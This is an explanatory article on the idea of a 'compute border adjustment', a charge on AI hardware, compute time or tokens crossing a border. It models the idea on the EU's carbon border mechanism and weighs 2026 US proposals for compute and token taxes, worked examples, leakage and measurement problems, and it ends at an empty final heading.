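# Compute Border Adjustment: Taxing and Restricting AI Hardware at the Border

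## What a compute border adjustment is

A compute border adjustment is a charge or condition that a state applies when computing power for artificial intelligence crosses its border. The computing power may take the form of hardware, rented time on machines in another country, or the output of an AI model. Strictly, the term covers only a charge that matches one the state already levies on computing power at home, so that no one can avoid the tax by buying from abroad.

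The term "compute border adjustment" is modelled on the Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM), the European Union's charge on certain imports for the carbon emitted in making them. As of December 2026 no law uses the term, and nobody appears to have published a proposal under that name. Researchers have proposed related taxes on AI, and the United States places duties on imported chips and conditions on exported ones. Whether any of these counts as a compute border adjustment depends on details that are easier to see in CBAM, whose rules are already set out precisely.

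### Compute and where it comes from

"Compute" is the computing power used to train and run AI models. People measure it in operations (single steps of arithmetic), in chip-hours (one chip working for one hour), or by the capacity of the chips somebody owns. An AI chip is a processor built or mainly used for this work, such as the H200 from the American company Nvidia. Chips vary widely in capacity, so analysts often convert a mixed stock into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia's older H100 chips that would have the same capacity.

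Nvidia, AMD and a few other companies design AI chips in the United States, and factories elsewhere make them. Reason's *Trump's 25 Percent Tariff on Chip Imports Is Really an Export Tax* (2026) puts the share of advanced chips fabricated outside the US at 90 percent, and most of that work happens in Taiwan. Other firms, in Taiwan, Mexico and several other countries, build the chips into servers. Data-centre operators buy the servers, and cloud providers such as Amazon and Microsoft rent them out by the hour. A company in Brazil can therefore use a server in Virginia that was built in Mexico with an American-designed chip made in Taiwan, without any hardware entering Brazil.

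The United States controls the designs at one end of this chain and imports most of the machines at the other. Hsiao (2026), in *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports*, counted $143.2 billion of computer processing unit imports in the first half of 2026. The Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimates that imports make up 80 percent of the computing equipment in American data centres, according to The Next Web's *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch*. A charge on hardware at the American border would therefore fall mostly on American data centres, which helps explain why the US has been much more willing to announce such charges than to collect them.

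### How the EU charges for carbon at the border

A border adjustment is a charge on imports equal to a domestic tax, sometimes with a refund of that tax on exports. Value-added tax is a familiar example. Most countries charge it on imports and refund it on exports, so a shirt bears the tax of the country where it is worn, regardless of where it was made.

The EU's carbon border charge, CBAM, applies the same idea to pollution. Under the EU's Emissions Trading System (ETS), factories and power plants must hand in one allowance for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. Governments give them some allowances for free, and they buy the rest. On its own, a system like this rewards a steelmaker for moving to a country with no carbon price, or its customers for buying there. When a taxed or regulated activity moves to a place without the tax or rule, this is called leakage. The emissions continue,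 and the EU loses the factory. CBAM is meant to prevent this. According to S&P Global, it covers iron and steel, aluminium, cement, hydrogen, fertilisers and electricity.

The importer, not the foreign factory, pays the CBAM charge. According to *EU CBAM*, by the law firm CMS, the charging phase began on 1 January 2026, and since 1 April, after a grace period at the border, only an "authorised CBAM declarant" may bring covered goods into the EU. Small importers are exempt, and ICAP, a forum of governments with carbon markets, puts the threshold at 50 tonnes of covered goods a year.

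Each declarant must then calculate the embedded emissions of its goods, which are the greenhouse gases released in making them. It can report measurements from the plant that made the goods, once an independent verifier has checked them. Or it can use default values, which the European Commission sets by product code and country of origin, as the National Law Review explains. GreenSutra's *CBAM Free Allocation Adjustment in 2026* (2026), a consultancy's guide to the rules, explains that the Commission raises the default values by 10 percent for 2026 imports, 20 percent for 2027 and 30 percent after that, but by only 1 percent for fertilisers. The mark-up gives foreign plants a reason to report their own measurements, and those with good records can usually show emissions below the marked-up defaults.

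The next step is a deduction for free allowances. European steelmakers still get most of their allowances free, so an importer charged for every tonne of emissions would pay more than its European rivals. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2620* (2025) therefore gives imports a matching discount. For each product, the Commission sets a benchmark derived from the one that fixes free allowances inside the EU. The benchmark is multiplied by a "CBAM factor", the share of free allocation that European producers keep that year, and by a correction factor that trims free allowances across all sectors when there are too many. The declarant subtracts the result from the emissions embedded in its goods. The CBAM factor is 97.5 percent in 2026, 95 percent in 2027 and 51.5 percent in 2030. It reaches zero in 2034, when both the free allowances and the discount end.

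The declarant must buy one certificate for each remaining tonne. The European Commission sets the certificate price at the weighted average auction price of ETS allowances, a method it describes in *Price of CBAM certificates*. It publishes one price per quarter for 2026 and will publish weekly prices from 2027. The price was €75.36 for the first quarter of 2026, €75.28 for the second and €82.32 for the third.

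The last step deducts any carbon price paid abroad, which makes CBAM an adjustment rather than a tariff. *EU sets rules for deducting third-country carbon costs under CBAM* (Haas, 2026) describes the rules the Commission adopted in the autumn. The systems it recognises include those of China, India, South Korea, Turkey and the United Kingdom. Importers can claim only what the producer actually paid, so they must first subtract free allowances, exemptions and refunds. This sharply limits deductions for Chinese goods because only allowances that companies bought with cash qualify, according to Caixin's *中国碳市场获欧盟“碳关税”认可 但免费配额不计入抵扣* (2026). The foreign charge must also apply to goods sold at home, not just to exports. Otherwise a government could tax only the steel bound for Europe, collecting money that would have gone to Brussels without charging the rest of its industry.

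Certificates first go on sale on 1 February 2027, and declarants have until 30 September 2027 to file their first annual declaration and hand in certificates for everything they imported in 2026, according to Silva (2026), in *European Commission outlines CBAM certificate purchase and surrender timetable*. From 2027, they must also hold enough certificates at the end of each quarter to cover at least half of the emissions in their imports so far that year, so they cannot leave the whole bill until the autumn.

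The rules are still changing. On 1 December 2026, the EU's member states and the European Parliament provisionally agreed to strengthen the mechanism, according to the Council of the EU's *Carbon border adjustment mechanism* (2026). In July, the Commission proposed changes to the ETS that would give out more free allowances, which the campaign group Sandbag criticises in *EU ETS amendments* (Neder, 2026). If CBAM sectors receive those extra allowances, equal treatment implies a bigger discount for imports too. Britain plans to start its own CBAM in 2027, and *UK unveils indicative CBAM calculation values for 2027* (Silva, 2026) reports a much lower cost to importers under the government's illustrative rates.

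### The formula, and one tonne of steel

Stripped to its core, a border adjustment is one line:

charge = (home rate − foreign rate) × embedded quantity

The charge never falls below zero, so a country that taxes more heavily than the EU earns its exporters no rebate. The working version for CBAM is a little longer. EFDA, a trade body for distributors of screws and other fasteners, writes it for its members roughly like this:

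charge = (emissions − benchmark × CBAM factor) × certificate price − carbon costs paid abroad

The long version reduces to the short one when free allowances end. The CBAM factor will be zero in 2034, which removes the benchmark. If the carbon costs paid abroad are written as the foreign rate times the emissions, both remaining terms contain the emissions, and factoring out the emissions leaves the home rate minus the foreign rate.

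GreenSutra works through a tonne of Indian hot-rolled flat steel that enters the EU in the third quarter of 2026, with default values and no carbon price paid in India:

| Step | Figure |
|---|---|
| Default emissions | 4.280 tonnes of CO₂ equivalent |
| With the 10 percent mark-up | 4.708 tonnes |
| Discount for free allowances (0.975 × 1.00 × 1.370) | 1.336 tonnes |
| Certificates due (4.708 − 1.336) | 3.372 |
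| Cost at €82.32 each | about €278 |

At the first-quarter price, the same 3.372 certificates cost about €254, which matches the €254.13 Smith gives for the same product in *European Commission provides critical CBAM cost component*. If the mill had paid, say, €40 in carbon tax on that tonne, the third-quarter bill would fall from about €278 to about €238.

Most of that €278 comes from the default value. The certificate price moved by 9 percent between the first and third quarters, but a product manager at the carbon-accounting firm CarbonChain told Smith that verified data from the mill could cut the cost to about a fifth. Exporters that can't measure and verify their emissions therefore pay the most, and some of them are in poorer countries. IISD (2026), a sustainable-development institute, puts the default cost for Vietnamese flat-rolled steel at 12 to 22 percent of its value.

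The free-allowance discount also keeps the charge much lower in 2026 than it will be in 2034. If a plant's emissions exactly equalled the benchmark of 1.370 tonnes per tonne of steel, its customer would owe certificates for 2.5 percent of those emissions in 2026, or a little under €3 per tonne of steel. In 2034, at the same certificate price and benchmark, the customer would owe about €113 per tonne.

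Unlike a standard tariff, which is fixed, the CBAM charge changes with carbon prices in the EU and abroad, according to *The Network Effects of the EU Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism* (2025), which models the charge's effects on trade. If a foreign steelmaker's customers are going to pay for carbon anyway, its government has a reason to price that carbon itself and keep the revenue.

### From carbon to compute

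In theory, the formula is easy to apply to compute. The home rate becomes a compute tax, which is a tax on AI hardware or on the computing work done with it. The foreign rate becomes any compute tax the supplier has paid in its own country. The embedded quantity becomes the amount of compute used to provide what the customer is buying.

Suppose a country taxes compute at $0.30 per H100-equivalent hour, and a company there rents two million hours from a data centre in a neighbouring country that taxes compute at $0.10 per hour. The border charge is the $0.20 difference times two million hours, or $400,000. If the neighbour raises its own tax to $0.30, the border charge falls to zero and the neighbour collects the whole $600,000. If the first country exempts universities from its compute tax, it ought to exempt the compute they rent from abroad too, for the same reason that CBAM passes on the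 discount for free allowances.

The home rate could be a percentage of the price of compute instead of a sum per hour. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which compares several ways to tax AI, suggests that a percentage may be more natural when firms buy data-centre compute, because an hour on a scarce new chip is worth more than an hour on an old one. Officials would not have to convert chips into H100-equivalents, but they would have to rely on the stated price, and a company that rents machines from its own foreign subsidiary can state nearly any price.

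The analogy with carbon is weaker for "embedded" compute. The carbon emitted in making a tonne of steel is fixed by the time the steel reaches the border, but an AI chip does its computing after it arrives. If a country taxes each hour that chips work inside its borders, a firm that imports a chip and installs it at home will pay that tax for as long as the chip runs, so a border charge on the chip as well would tax it twice. Leakage would instead come from firms that keep their chips in data centres abroad and bring in only the computing time or the results.

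With a tax on the sale of chips, by contrast, the import charge does match the domestic charge, much as a duty on imported whisky matches the excise on domestic whisky. But in a country that makes no AI chips, which is nearly every country, the import charge would be the entire tax because there would be no domestic chips to tax.

What a state should charge at the border depends on what it taxes at home. That choice matters a good deal for enforcement because some of the three candidates are easier to observe than others.

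### What an office could see at the border

Chips are easy to tax or restrict at the border, within limits, because they are physical objects that pass through a port or an airport with a customs code, a declared value and a model number. A customs officer can count them and look up what each can do.

Counting chips fairly takes more care. The US government once drafted a plan that would have required chipmakers to match every imported chip with one made in America. Tom's Hardware, discussing a *Wall Street Journal* report on the plan, pointed out that a million phone processors are not equivalent to a million high-performance chips, and that nobody had explained how officials would count them. Capacity-weighted units such as the H100-equivalent would account for the difference in performance. Many chips also travel inside finished servers, so a duty on loose chips misses them unless the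 law covers servers too.

Customs officers cannot check at the border how a chip will be used later, so they have to rely on the importer's declaration. The United States already faces this problem with its January 2026 duty on certain advanced chips, which depends on their end use and has separate customs headings for chips that will go into, for example, factory robotics or the public sector. *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff*, by the law firm White & Case, notes that the instructions did not say how importers should prove the end use. For other goods with end-use rules, American customs requires importers to keep records that show the actual use.

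**Rented chip time** never passes through customs, so a tax office would have to tax it using the contract, invoice and usage log. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* describes a tax on every purchase of data-centre compute, which the data-centre operator could pay on the buyer's behalf. This works well when the operator is a domestic company. When the operator is foreign, the tax office must either make it register, as many countries do with foreign sellers of digital services under value-added tax, or collect from the customer, who has the invoice but less reason to report the purchase.

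Even perfect invoices would leave two gaps. The first is that general-purpose cloud bills mix AI with services such as payroll software and video storage, and the paper concedes that the distinction between AI and other work could be hard to define and administer. The second gap is more serious. If an AI developer serves domestic customers from its own foreign data centre, those customers are buying the model's answers rather than compute, so there is no cross-border sale of compute to tax.

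**The AI output** is what those customers receive. AI companies usually measure and bill it in tokens, which are fragments of text often shorter than a word. A token tax is a tax on these units. *Position* (2026), a paper on token taxes, describes a scheme in which the tax is a percentage of the tokens' price. The cloud company that runs the model would count the billed tokens, have the figures audited and report the total to the government. The tax would go to the country where people use the tokens rather than the one where the model runs.

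A tax on use treats foreign and domestic models alike, as value-added tax does, so it has a border adjustment built in. The difficulty is that the seller holds the records needed to assess the tax. A tax office in Nairobi, for example, would need figures from a cloud company in Oregon, including which of its users are in Kenya.

Default values could replace some of the missing data, as they do for carbon. If a foreign provider did not share its usage logs, a tax office could assume a set number of chip-seconds per thousand tokens, add a mark-up and leave the provider to prove that it used less. The assumed figure would quickly go out of date, though, because a software update can change how much compute a model needs for a given answer, whereas steelmaking methods change over decades.

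Any count of tokens would also miss some compute. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* observes that much of the work of developing a model happens before anyone uses it, so a tax on use does not cover it fully. In the extreme case, a developer trains a model abroad and publishes it for anyone to download, and the product of a very large amount of compute crosses the border once, as a single free file. Software that a foreign firm wrote with AI is nearly as hard to tax, because nothing in the program records how many tokens were used to write it. CBAM can trace carbon through the raw materials of a finished product because the weight of steel in a bolt, for example, is known, but there is no equivalent measure for the compute used to make a program.

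Chips are the easiest thing for officials to observe, but they are the wrong thing to charge if the domestic tax falls on computing work. Computing hours and tokens match that tax more closely, but officials would have to measure them mostly from the taxpayer's own records.

### Three reasons to charge at the border

Governments have had aims other than matching a tax. A border measure on compute can have three main purposes, and people confuse them because a measure on the same shipment of chips can serve all three.

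Border adjustment is named for its purpose of matching a domestic tax, and only measures with that purpose are border adjustments in the strict sense. A state that wants to tax compute, or what people do with it, would use one to keep the tax from driving the activity abroad. This requires a domestic tax to match, and taxes on compute itself are still proposals.

Pricing or limiting a rival's access to AI hardware is a security measure. The strictest tool is an export control, a rule that forbids an export or requires a government licence for it. A less strict one is an export tax, a payment to the exporting state that depends on selling goods abroad. The Tax Policy Center, an American research group, used that term for the deal in which Nvidia and AMD agreed to give Washington a share of their chip sales to China, and it warned that such taxes push firms towards making and selling whatever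 is not taxed. The US Constitution prohibits export tariffs, and the government has since found an indirect way to collect its share. Chips made in Taiwan for Chinese buyers must first go to the United States, where an independent laboratory tests them and they incur a 25 percent import duty, according to HotHardware's *Trump Outlines 25% Tariff On Advanced AMD And NVIDIA AI Chips*, which cites Reuters. Reason calls the duty an export tax in its headline. The Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises Congress, has examined at length whether American law allows the arrangement.

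When a border adjustment applies to exports at all, as in a value-added tax, it refunds the domestic tax as the goods leave. Here the government instead adds a charge on exports to make foreign buyers pay more than domestic ones.

Tariffs have long been used to bring manufacturing home. The United States does this with the Section 232 tariff, an import duty that the President can impose on national security grounds under a 1962 trade law. On 14 January 2026, President Trump used it to impose a 25 percent duty on certain advanced chips, with exceptions for chips that support American supply chains and factories, according to KPMG's *United States imposes immediate 25% tariff on certain advanced computing chips* (2026). The exceptions include chips for American data centres, which is why Hsiao found that the duty had not meaningfully applied to the $143.2 billion of imports. *Trump wants to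 ban US companies from building overseas data centers* (Morales, 2026) reported that in November Trump went further and floated a ban on American companies building data centres overseas, or a "tremendous tax" instead. Such a tax would at least target compute that has moved abroad, but it would not be a border adjustment, because the same companies pay no matching tax on the data centres they build at home.

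Unlike the other two, a true border adjustment disappears when the exporting country adopts the same tax. If Taiwan put its own 25 percent tax on every advanced chip it made, wherever the chip was sold, a border adjustment at the same rate would drop to zero because the chips would already have been taxed. A tariff meant to bring factories to Arizona would stay the same because the chips would still be made in Taiwan. A charge meant to make China pay more would also stay the same. The difference matters in trade law too, which generally treats a charge that equals a domestic tax more favorably than one that singles out foreign goods.

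The January duty fails that test. It collects money on chips bound for China and offers an exemption to companies that build in America, but nothing in it depends on what another government charges. The statute, Section 232, uses "adjust" in a different sense. It lets the President "adjust the imports" of a product, which means only that the President may restrict them or make them more expensive.

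## Proposed taxes on compute and tokens, and the border charge they would need

The domestic taxes that a compute border adjustment would match are still proposals, but many appeared in 2026, mostly in the US. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists options including a tax on computer equipment, a fee on exported chips, a tax on cloud computing and a token tax. Such taxes are usually meant to raise revenue. About three-quarters of US federal revenue comes from taxes on labour, so if AI replaced workers on a large scale, the government would lose income just as more people needed its help.

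### The proposals of 2026

Some proposals would tax computing equipment. On 6 August Senator Ron Wyden, the senior Democrat on the Senate Finance Committee, published a plan to end the tax break that lets data-centre owners deduct the full cost of new equipment at once. The plan would also tax the gross receipts of companies that operate data centres in the United States. Leddy reports in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* that Wyden expected to release a discussion draft in the autumn.

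Other proposals tax computation, usually through electricity use, which is already metered. H.R. 10102, a bill from Representative Andrea Salinas, would charge data centres with more than one megawatt of capacity one cent per kilowatt-hour, which Salinas expects to raise $1.76 billion a year. An H100 chip draws about 700 watts at full load, so the tax would come to roughly one cent per chip-hour, including cooling and the rest of the server. Virginia's legislature has already approved a tax tied to data centres' electricity use, apparently the first in the country, according to *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*. A FLOP tax would target computation more directly by charging for each floating-point operation a chip performs.

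Token taxes have the most supporters. The investor Mark Cuban has suggested a federal charge per token, and Tom Steyer, while running for governor of California, proposed "a fraction of a cent" per unit of data that large AI companies process, as Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI* (2026) reported. Gabriel Weinberg, the founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, suggests a tax of 10 percent of the price. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has suggested a tax of about 3 percent of the revenue from models, which would not require counting tokens.

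The most detailed bill is H.R. 10044, the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026), which Representative Greg Casar introduced on 6 August and the House referred to two committees. A large AI company would owe 2 percent of the value of its tokens or 3 percent of its AI revenue, whichever is greater. Those rates would rise when unemployment exceeds 5 percent (Osmonbekov, 2026, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*). The money would pay for jobs in areas such as construction and child care. The House had recorded no vote on the bill by late August, according to PRIA's bill-tracking page, *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, and the bill lapses if Congress does not pass it by early January 2027.

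### Stocks, flows and the price of steel

Much of this debate draws on a working paper by the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood, which separates taxes on the stock of compute from taxes on the flow of what it produces. Albrecht (2026) explains the distinction in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*. Owners of chips and data centres pay a stock tax even if the equipment sits idle, while a flow tax falls on the tokens, images and services it produces.

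Korinek and Lockwood dislike the stock version and compare it to taxing steel during the industrial revolution. Steel went into railways, ships and machines, so a tax on it would have raised the cost of nearly everything else. The comparison draws on a standard result in public finance. In 1971, the economists Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees proved that a government that needs revenue should tax final consumption rather than the inputs businesses use in production.

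Suppose a hospital can read a batch of scans with $80 of compute or $100 of a radiologist's time. A 30 percent compute tax raises the price of the compute to $104, so the hospital hires the radiologist. The government collects no compute tax, and the scans cost $20 more than they needed to.

An hourly charge on chips is also open to this objection. It rises and falls with use, as a flow tax does, but most renters of AI chips are businesses, so it is still a tax on an input. A token tax has the same problem when a business buys the tokens. Korinek and Lockwood would therefore exempt sales to businesses, and Albrecht replies that this leaves an ordinary sales tax or value-added tax on AI services for consumers. That seems right, and it would make the tax easier to apply at the border, because governments have decades of practice at applying value-added tax to imports.

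### How each tax leaks

Companies can avoid a tax on machines by building their next data centre abroad. Analysts at the Tax Foundation, an American think tank, made this criticism of Wyden's plan, which does not cover investment abroad. A charge on imported chips would miss machines that stay abroad, so the border charge would have to convert the machine tax into a price per hour of computing.

Converting a domestic tax on chips into an hourly charge requires guessing how long a chip will last and how much it will be used. A 10 percent tax on a $30,000 chip is $3,000. If the chip is in use 60 percent of the time for four years, or about 21,000 hours, the tax comes to 14 cents an hour. If it lasts six years, the tax comes to less than 10 cents an hour. Officials would have to choose a lifetime, and importers would argue for a long one to lower the charge.

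A tax on computing work already has an hourly rate, which makes it easier to match with a border charge. Customers can also avoid it faster, because they can rent chips in another country without building anything. Kravcenko, an economist in Riga, suggests in *As the US debates taxing AI, why should Latvia care?* that Latvia could offer itself as "a compute tax haven of sorts". Riga has a 10-megawatt data centre for AI and other heavy computing, enough for perhaps 7,500 H100s. If they ran all year, avoiding a tax of 30 cents per chip-hour would save tenants about $20 million. Kravcenko doubts that Latvia would collect much tax from this business, because the contracts and intellectual property would stay abroad. The gains would be in investment, payments towards the grid and some technical jobs.

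Whether a token tax shifts business to foreign companies depends on who owes it. If the United States taxed American companies on every token they sold, a rival in Paris could undercut them in both France and the United States. A tax on every token Americans bought would avoid this, because the company in Paris would owe the same on those sales as one in San Francisco.

### A million chip-hours

In the previous section's illustrative example, the tax is $0.30 per chip-hour at home and $0.10 abroad. A home company that rents a million chip-hours from a foreign data centre owes a border charge of $0.20 on each, the difference between the two rates, or $200,000 in total. The data centre has already paid $100,000 to its own government, so the total tax is $300,000, the same as on a million chip-hours at home.

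Exports are the reverse case. A home data centre that rents a million hours to a foreign customer owes $300,000 in tax, while its foreign rivals owe only $100,000, so it needs a refund to compete. If the home country refunds the full $300,000 and the foreign country has its own border charge, the foreign country collects $100,000 on the imported hours, the same as on local ones.

| A million hours | Tax where the chips run | Charge where the customer is | Total |
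|---|---|---|---|
| Import, no border charge | $100,000 | $0 | $100,000 |
| Import, with border charge | $100,000 | $200,000 | $300,000 |
| Export, no refund | $300,000 | $0 | $300,000 |
| Export, full refund, foreign border charge | $0 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Export, full refund, no foreign border charge | $0 | $0 | $0 |

In the last row, the exported hours go untaxed and undercut local ones by $100,000, so a home country that wanted only to equalise the tax would refund $200,000. Refunds also affect what importers owe. If the foreign country refunded its own $100,000 on the imported hours, the data centre would have paid no tax, and the home country's border charge would rise to $300,000. The customer would pay the same total, but the home country would collect all the tax.

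Refunds could be expensive for a country that sells a lot of compute abroad. A country that imported a million hours of compute and exported three million would collect $200,000 at the border and refund $900,000. The United States, which runs AI services for much of the world, would probably be in this position. Whether it should pay the refunds depends on why it taxes compute. If the tax is meant to help American workers who lose their jobs to AI, there is a case for refunding it on compute sold to foreign customers. If the tax is meant to slow AI down or cover the local costs of data centres, refunds defeat its purpose, because a data centre in Virginia strains the local grid wherever its customers are.

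### Collecting where people use the AI

A government can avoid most of this arithmetic by taxing the customer's purchase. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026), the source of the billing scheme in the previous section, proposes that each country tax the tokens billed to users there. The government then has no foreign rate to subtract, and it owes no refund on exports because it never taxed them.

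Like Korinek and Lockwood, Irwin and colleagues would tax only final consumption. This answers the steel objection but fits poorly with their own argument for the tax, which is that companies have a tax incentive to replace workers with AI. A bank that replaces its call centre workers with a chatbot buys its tokens as a business, so it would be exempt. The tax could still raise money to support those workers, but it would not discourage the bank from replacing them.

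Sean Bray of the Tax Foundation would extend value-added tax to the digital services it does not yet cover rather than create a new tax, according to Bloomberg Government. About 170 countries have a value-added tax and could do this without creating a border charge. The United States, which has the most AI companies, has no value-added tax and would have to create one.

### Handing out free allowances

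Another remedy, which needs no border charge, is to give companies less reason to move. In *AI Cap-and-Trade*, Bornstein and Bedi (2026) copy the EU's treatment of steelmakers. Companies that run AI above a certain scale would need allowances for the power they use, and the government would give these out free. Bornstein and Bedi fear that companies would relocate if they had to buy them, and coin the term "AI leakage" for this. Their allowances are based on power use, unlike permits weighted by a model's danger, which belong with AI safety rules.

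Each company's allocation follows a formula:

allowances = computing done × benchmark × assistance factor

The benchmark is a standard amount of power per operation. A company that uses less can sell its spare allowances to one that uses more. The assistance factor is normally 1, but the government could raise it for companies likely to leave. The scheme covers only inference (running finished models for customers) because Bornstein and Bedi think a cap on training would harm research.

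They also offer a proof that an allowance price would make companies compute less. In their model, a company gains from more computing, with diminishing returns, and pays a running cost *a* for each operation. The best amount of computing for the company is (k/a)^(1/(k+1)), where *k* describes how fast the returns diminish. An allowance price *b* raises the cost of each operation to *a* + *b*, which lowers this amount to (k/(a+b))^(1/(k+1)). If *k* is 1 and the allowance price equals the running cost, the company does about 29 percent less computing.

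But the proof treats the company's allocation as fixed, while the formula ties it to how much computing the company does. If a company exactly at the benchmark does more computing, it gets enough extra allowances to cover the extra power, perhaps after a year or two. It still has a reason to use less power per operation but hardly any reason to compute less. Free allowances also do nothing about foreign AI services that face no cap, and they raise no money, whereas most of the 2026 proposals are meant to raise it. They look more like a way to phase in a border charge, as in the EU, than a replacement for one.

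### Moving the servers in a simulated economy

*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) provides some evidence on how much the location of servers matters. It simulates 2,000 households, a business sector, a government and the rest of the world over 600 periods, with every payment by one party counted as income to another. Wossnig reports averages over runs with different random draws. In the main version, a country like Britain imports its AI, and the foreign owner charges a markup worth about 13 percent of the country's output, which leaves the country as a licence fee.

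Wossnig tests two taxes on this money: a 10 percent levy on the value of AI sold in the country, and a 30 percent tax withheld from the licence fee as it leaves. As the share of AI servers inside the country falls from 100 percent to 20 percent, the levy raises about 3.7 percent of output throughout, and the withholding tax about 3.9 percent.

Neither tax is a compute tax. Their revenue stays flat because neither depends on where the servers are, and Wossnig acknowledges that this follows from how the model defines them. A tax on chip-hours in domestic data centres would lose four-fifths of its base in the same relocation of servers, unless a border charge covered the hours that customers now bought from abroad. The simulation helps to show how much of a compute tax's base a border charge would have to recover, and why a tax on sales to local customers would have less need of one.

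A sales tax is most vulnerable to avoidance through paperwork. In another run of the model, the foreign owner can book its income through a company in a low-tax country. With both levies and a robot tax in force, revenue falls from about 7.6 percent of output to 5.3 percent as the owner gets better at shifting income. An hourly border charge is somewhat harder to avoid, because a company can invent a price for sales between its own subsidiaries more easily than it can hide a million hours of computing. The percentages mean little outside the model, because Wossnig assumed the size of the markup and few tax treaties would allow a 30 percent withholding rate.

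### Can anyone measure it?

With **remote access**, a tax office has to find out where the customer is. A billing address is the obvious evidence, but it can be misleading because a multinational could buy its tokens through a subsidiary in a country without the tax and share the account with staff everywhere. Kravcenko expects companies to respond to an American tax by changing both which entity sends the bill and where the model runs.

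The next worry is **misreported tokens**. Irwin and colleagues imagine an AI company that overcharges its customers while under-reporting to the tax office. This is possible because the same sentence can split into tokens in more than one valid way, and many models produce reasoning that the customer never sees. The company could also run a cheaper model than the one it claims to be running.

Irwin and colleagues propose verifying token counts in three stages. First, the cloud company that runs the chips checks the count against its own records. If that fails, the tax office applies a standard rate for that type of model, much like the EU's default values for carbon. As a last resort, auditors examine the model from the inside. Irwin and colleagues concede that nobody has yet solved the first two, so for now only the last would work. That would be hard to require at a border, because a foreign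 company would have to open its most valuable secrets to another country's tax inspectors. The first stage has a further problem, because Google and some other companies own both the model and the cloud it runs on and would be checking the counts on which they owe tax.

Taxing a percentage of the customer's invoice would avoid most of this trouble, because auditors already know how to check invoices. This is presumably why Casar's bill has revenue as its other base, although Casar argued in The American Prospect for measuring computing power alongside tokens. But a percentage tax would not cover free AI, such as chatbots funded by advertising, and would be hard to apply to AI sold as part of an office software bundle.

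For **models trained abroad**, countries would also have to decide how much of the training each should tax. Bornstein and Bedi put the largest training runs at close to 10²⁷ operations. An H100 that sustains 400 trillion operations a second would need about 700 million hours for that. At the example's border charge of $0.20 an hour, the bill would be about $140 million. If twenty countries had the same tax and each charged the full amount, the developer would owe $2.8 billion for one training run. The countries would have to divide the training among them, perhaps by sales, but that wouldn't work for a model that anyone can download for free, because it has no sales.

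**Self-hosted models** escape a token tax altogether, because a company that downloads an open model and runs it on its own machines is never billed for tokens. Irwin and colleagues suggest an international register of advanced chips, and hardware that can provide proof of how people use it. Casar's bill would tax the company that runs the model, but only if it does so to reduce workforce costs, according to Representative Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026). Proving that purpose could be difficult, as few companies will record it once it is taxable.

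A chip-hour tax does apply to these companies, because it is charged whichever model the chips run. It doesn't cover customers who buy answers from a foreign data centre, but a token tax does. Irwin and colleagues are open to combining the two. A combined tax would need a credit, so that a company that had paid tax on its chip-hours did not also pay the full token tax when it sold the tokens.

Efficiency gains shrink the base of a FLOP tax even if no one evades it. Irwin and colleagues point out that if a developer halves the operations needed to produce a thousand tokens, a FLOP tax collects half as much while a token tax collects the same. But a fixed charge per token rises relative to the price as tokens get cheaper. Wossnig reports an estimate that token prices have fallen about two-hundredfold a year. If a million tokens cost $10 and the tax on them is $1, the rate is 10 percent. After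 one such fall, the tokens cost 5 cents and the same $1 is a tax of 2,000 percent. A tax set as a percentage of the price avoids this, and it needs no correction at the border when a foreign model is more or less efficient than a domestic one.

### What a border charge can't fix

Critics of compute taxes often begin by arguing that data centres would move abroad. *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake*, from the American technology think tank ITIF, warns that investment would go to countries such as Brazil, Mexico and the United Arab Emirates. Albrecht, an economist, names Canada and the Gulf states. A border charge would address part of this problem, because a data centre in Canada would have no tax advantage in selling to Americans. To compete for customers elsewhere, American data centres would need a refund of the tax on those exports. A border charge would not answer ITIF's other objection,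 that a tax in one country would do little to slow AI worldwide.

A border charge strengthens the steel objection. Without the charge, a drug company that found compute too expensive at home could avoid the tax by renting it in Canada. The more effectively the charge prevents this avoidance, the more completely the country taxes an input to its own industry.

Supporters of a compute tax reply that labor is already taxed. Wossnig notes that taxes make up about a third of the cost of employing someone in rich countries. If $33 of the radiologist's $100 is tax, the radiologist's time costs society only $67, less than the $80 of compute, so without a compute tax the hospital makes the wasteful choice. But this is true only if the radiologist would otherwise be out of work. If another hospital would pay $100 for the same hours, those hours are worth $100, and the compute tax is wasteful again.

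Much depends on whether people who lose work to AI find other jobs. ITIF expects they will. It puts at most 8 percent of jobs at high risk of automation, and calculates that labour's share of national income, now about 57 percent, would have to fall by 5 points in a single year before tax revenue declined. Labour's share has fallen by about 0.1 percent a year over the past 73 years. This is a fair description of the past, but supporters of the tax worry that the future will be different. Casar's sliding rate is a sensible response to the disagreement, since the tax stays low if ITIF is right. Albrecht would still rather cut taxes on labour than add one on machines. Cutting them would remove the same bias without requiring anyone to define compute.

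Taxable AI compute is hard to define. Albrecht asks whether a chip that renders a video game counts, or a phone that corrects spelling. A size threshold, like the one megawatt in Salinas's bill, would exclude phones and gaming computers but still cover a large data centre that mostly streams films.

Revenue is a weaker argument for supporters. Korinek, who takes the threat to jobs seriously, says a compute tax would raise only "a little bit of money". Gordon and Patel, in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, add that a tax high enough to slow AI shrinks its own base, while one that raises substantial revenue probably won't slow AI much. In Wossnig's simulation, revenue keeps rising as the levy on AI increases to 40 percent, but output falls to about 78 percent of its untaxed level once the AI owner responds by supplying less. The size of that loss depends on assumptions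 that nobody has been able to test, because no country has taxed AI this way.

The textbook advice against taxing inputs can be weaker for a country that imports its AI. Diamond and Mirrlees assumed that the government could tax pure profits, but such a country often can't, because the profits leave as licence fees. In that case, a border tax on AI may be a poor tax but still better than the alternatives.

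### The American response

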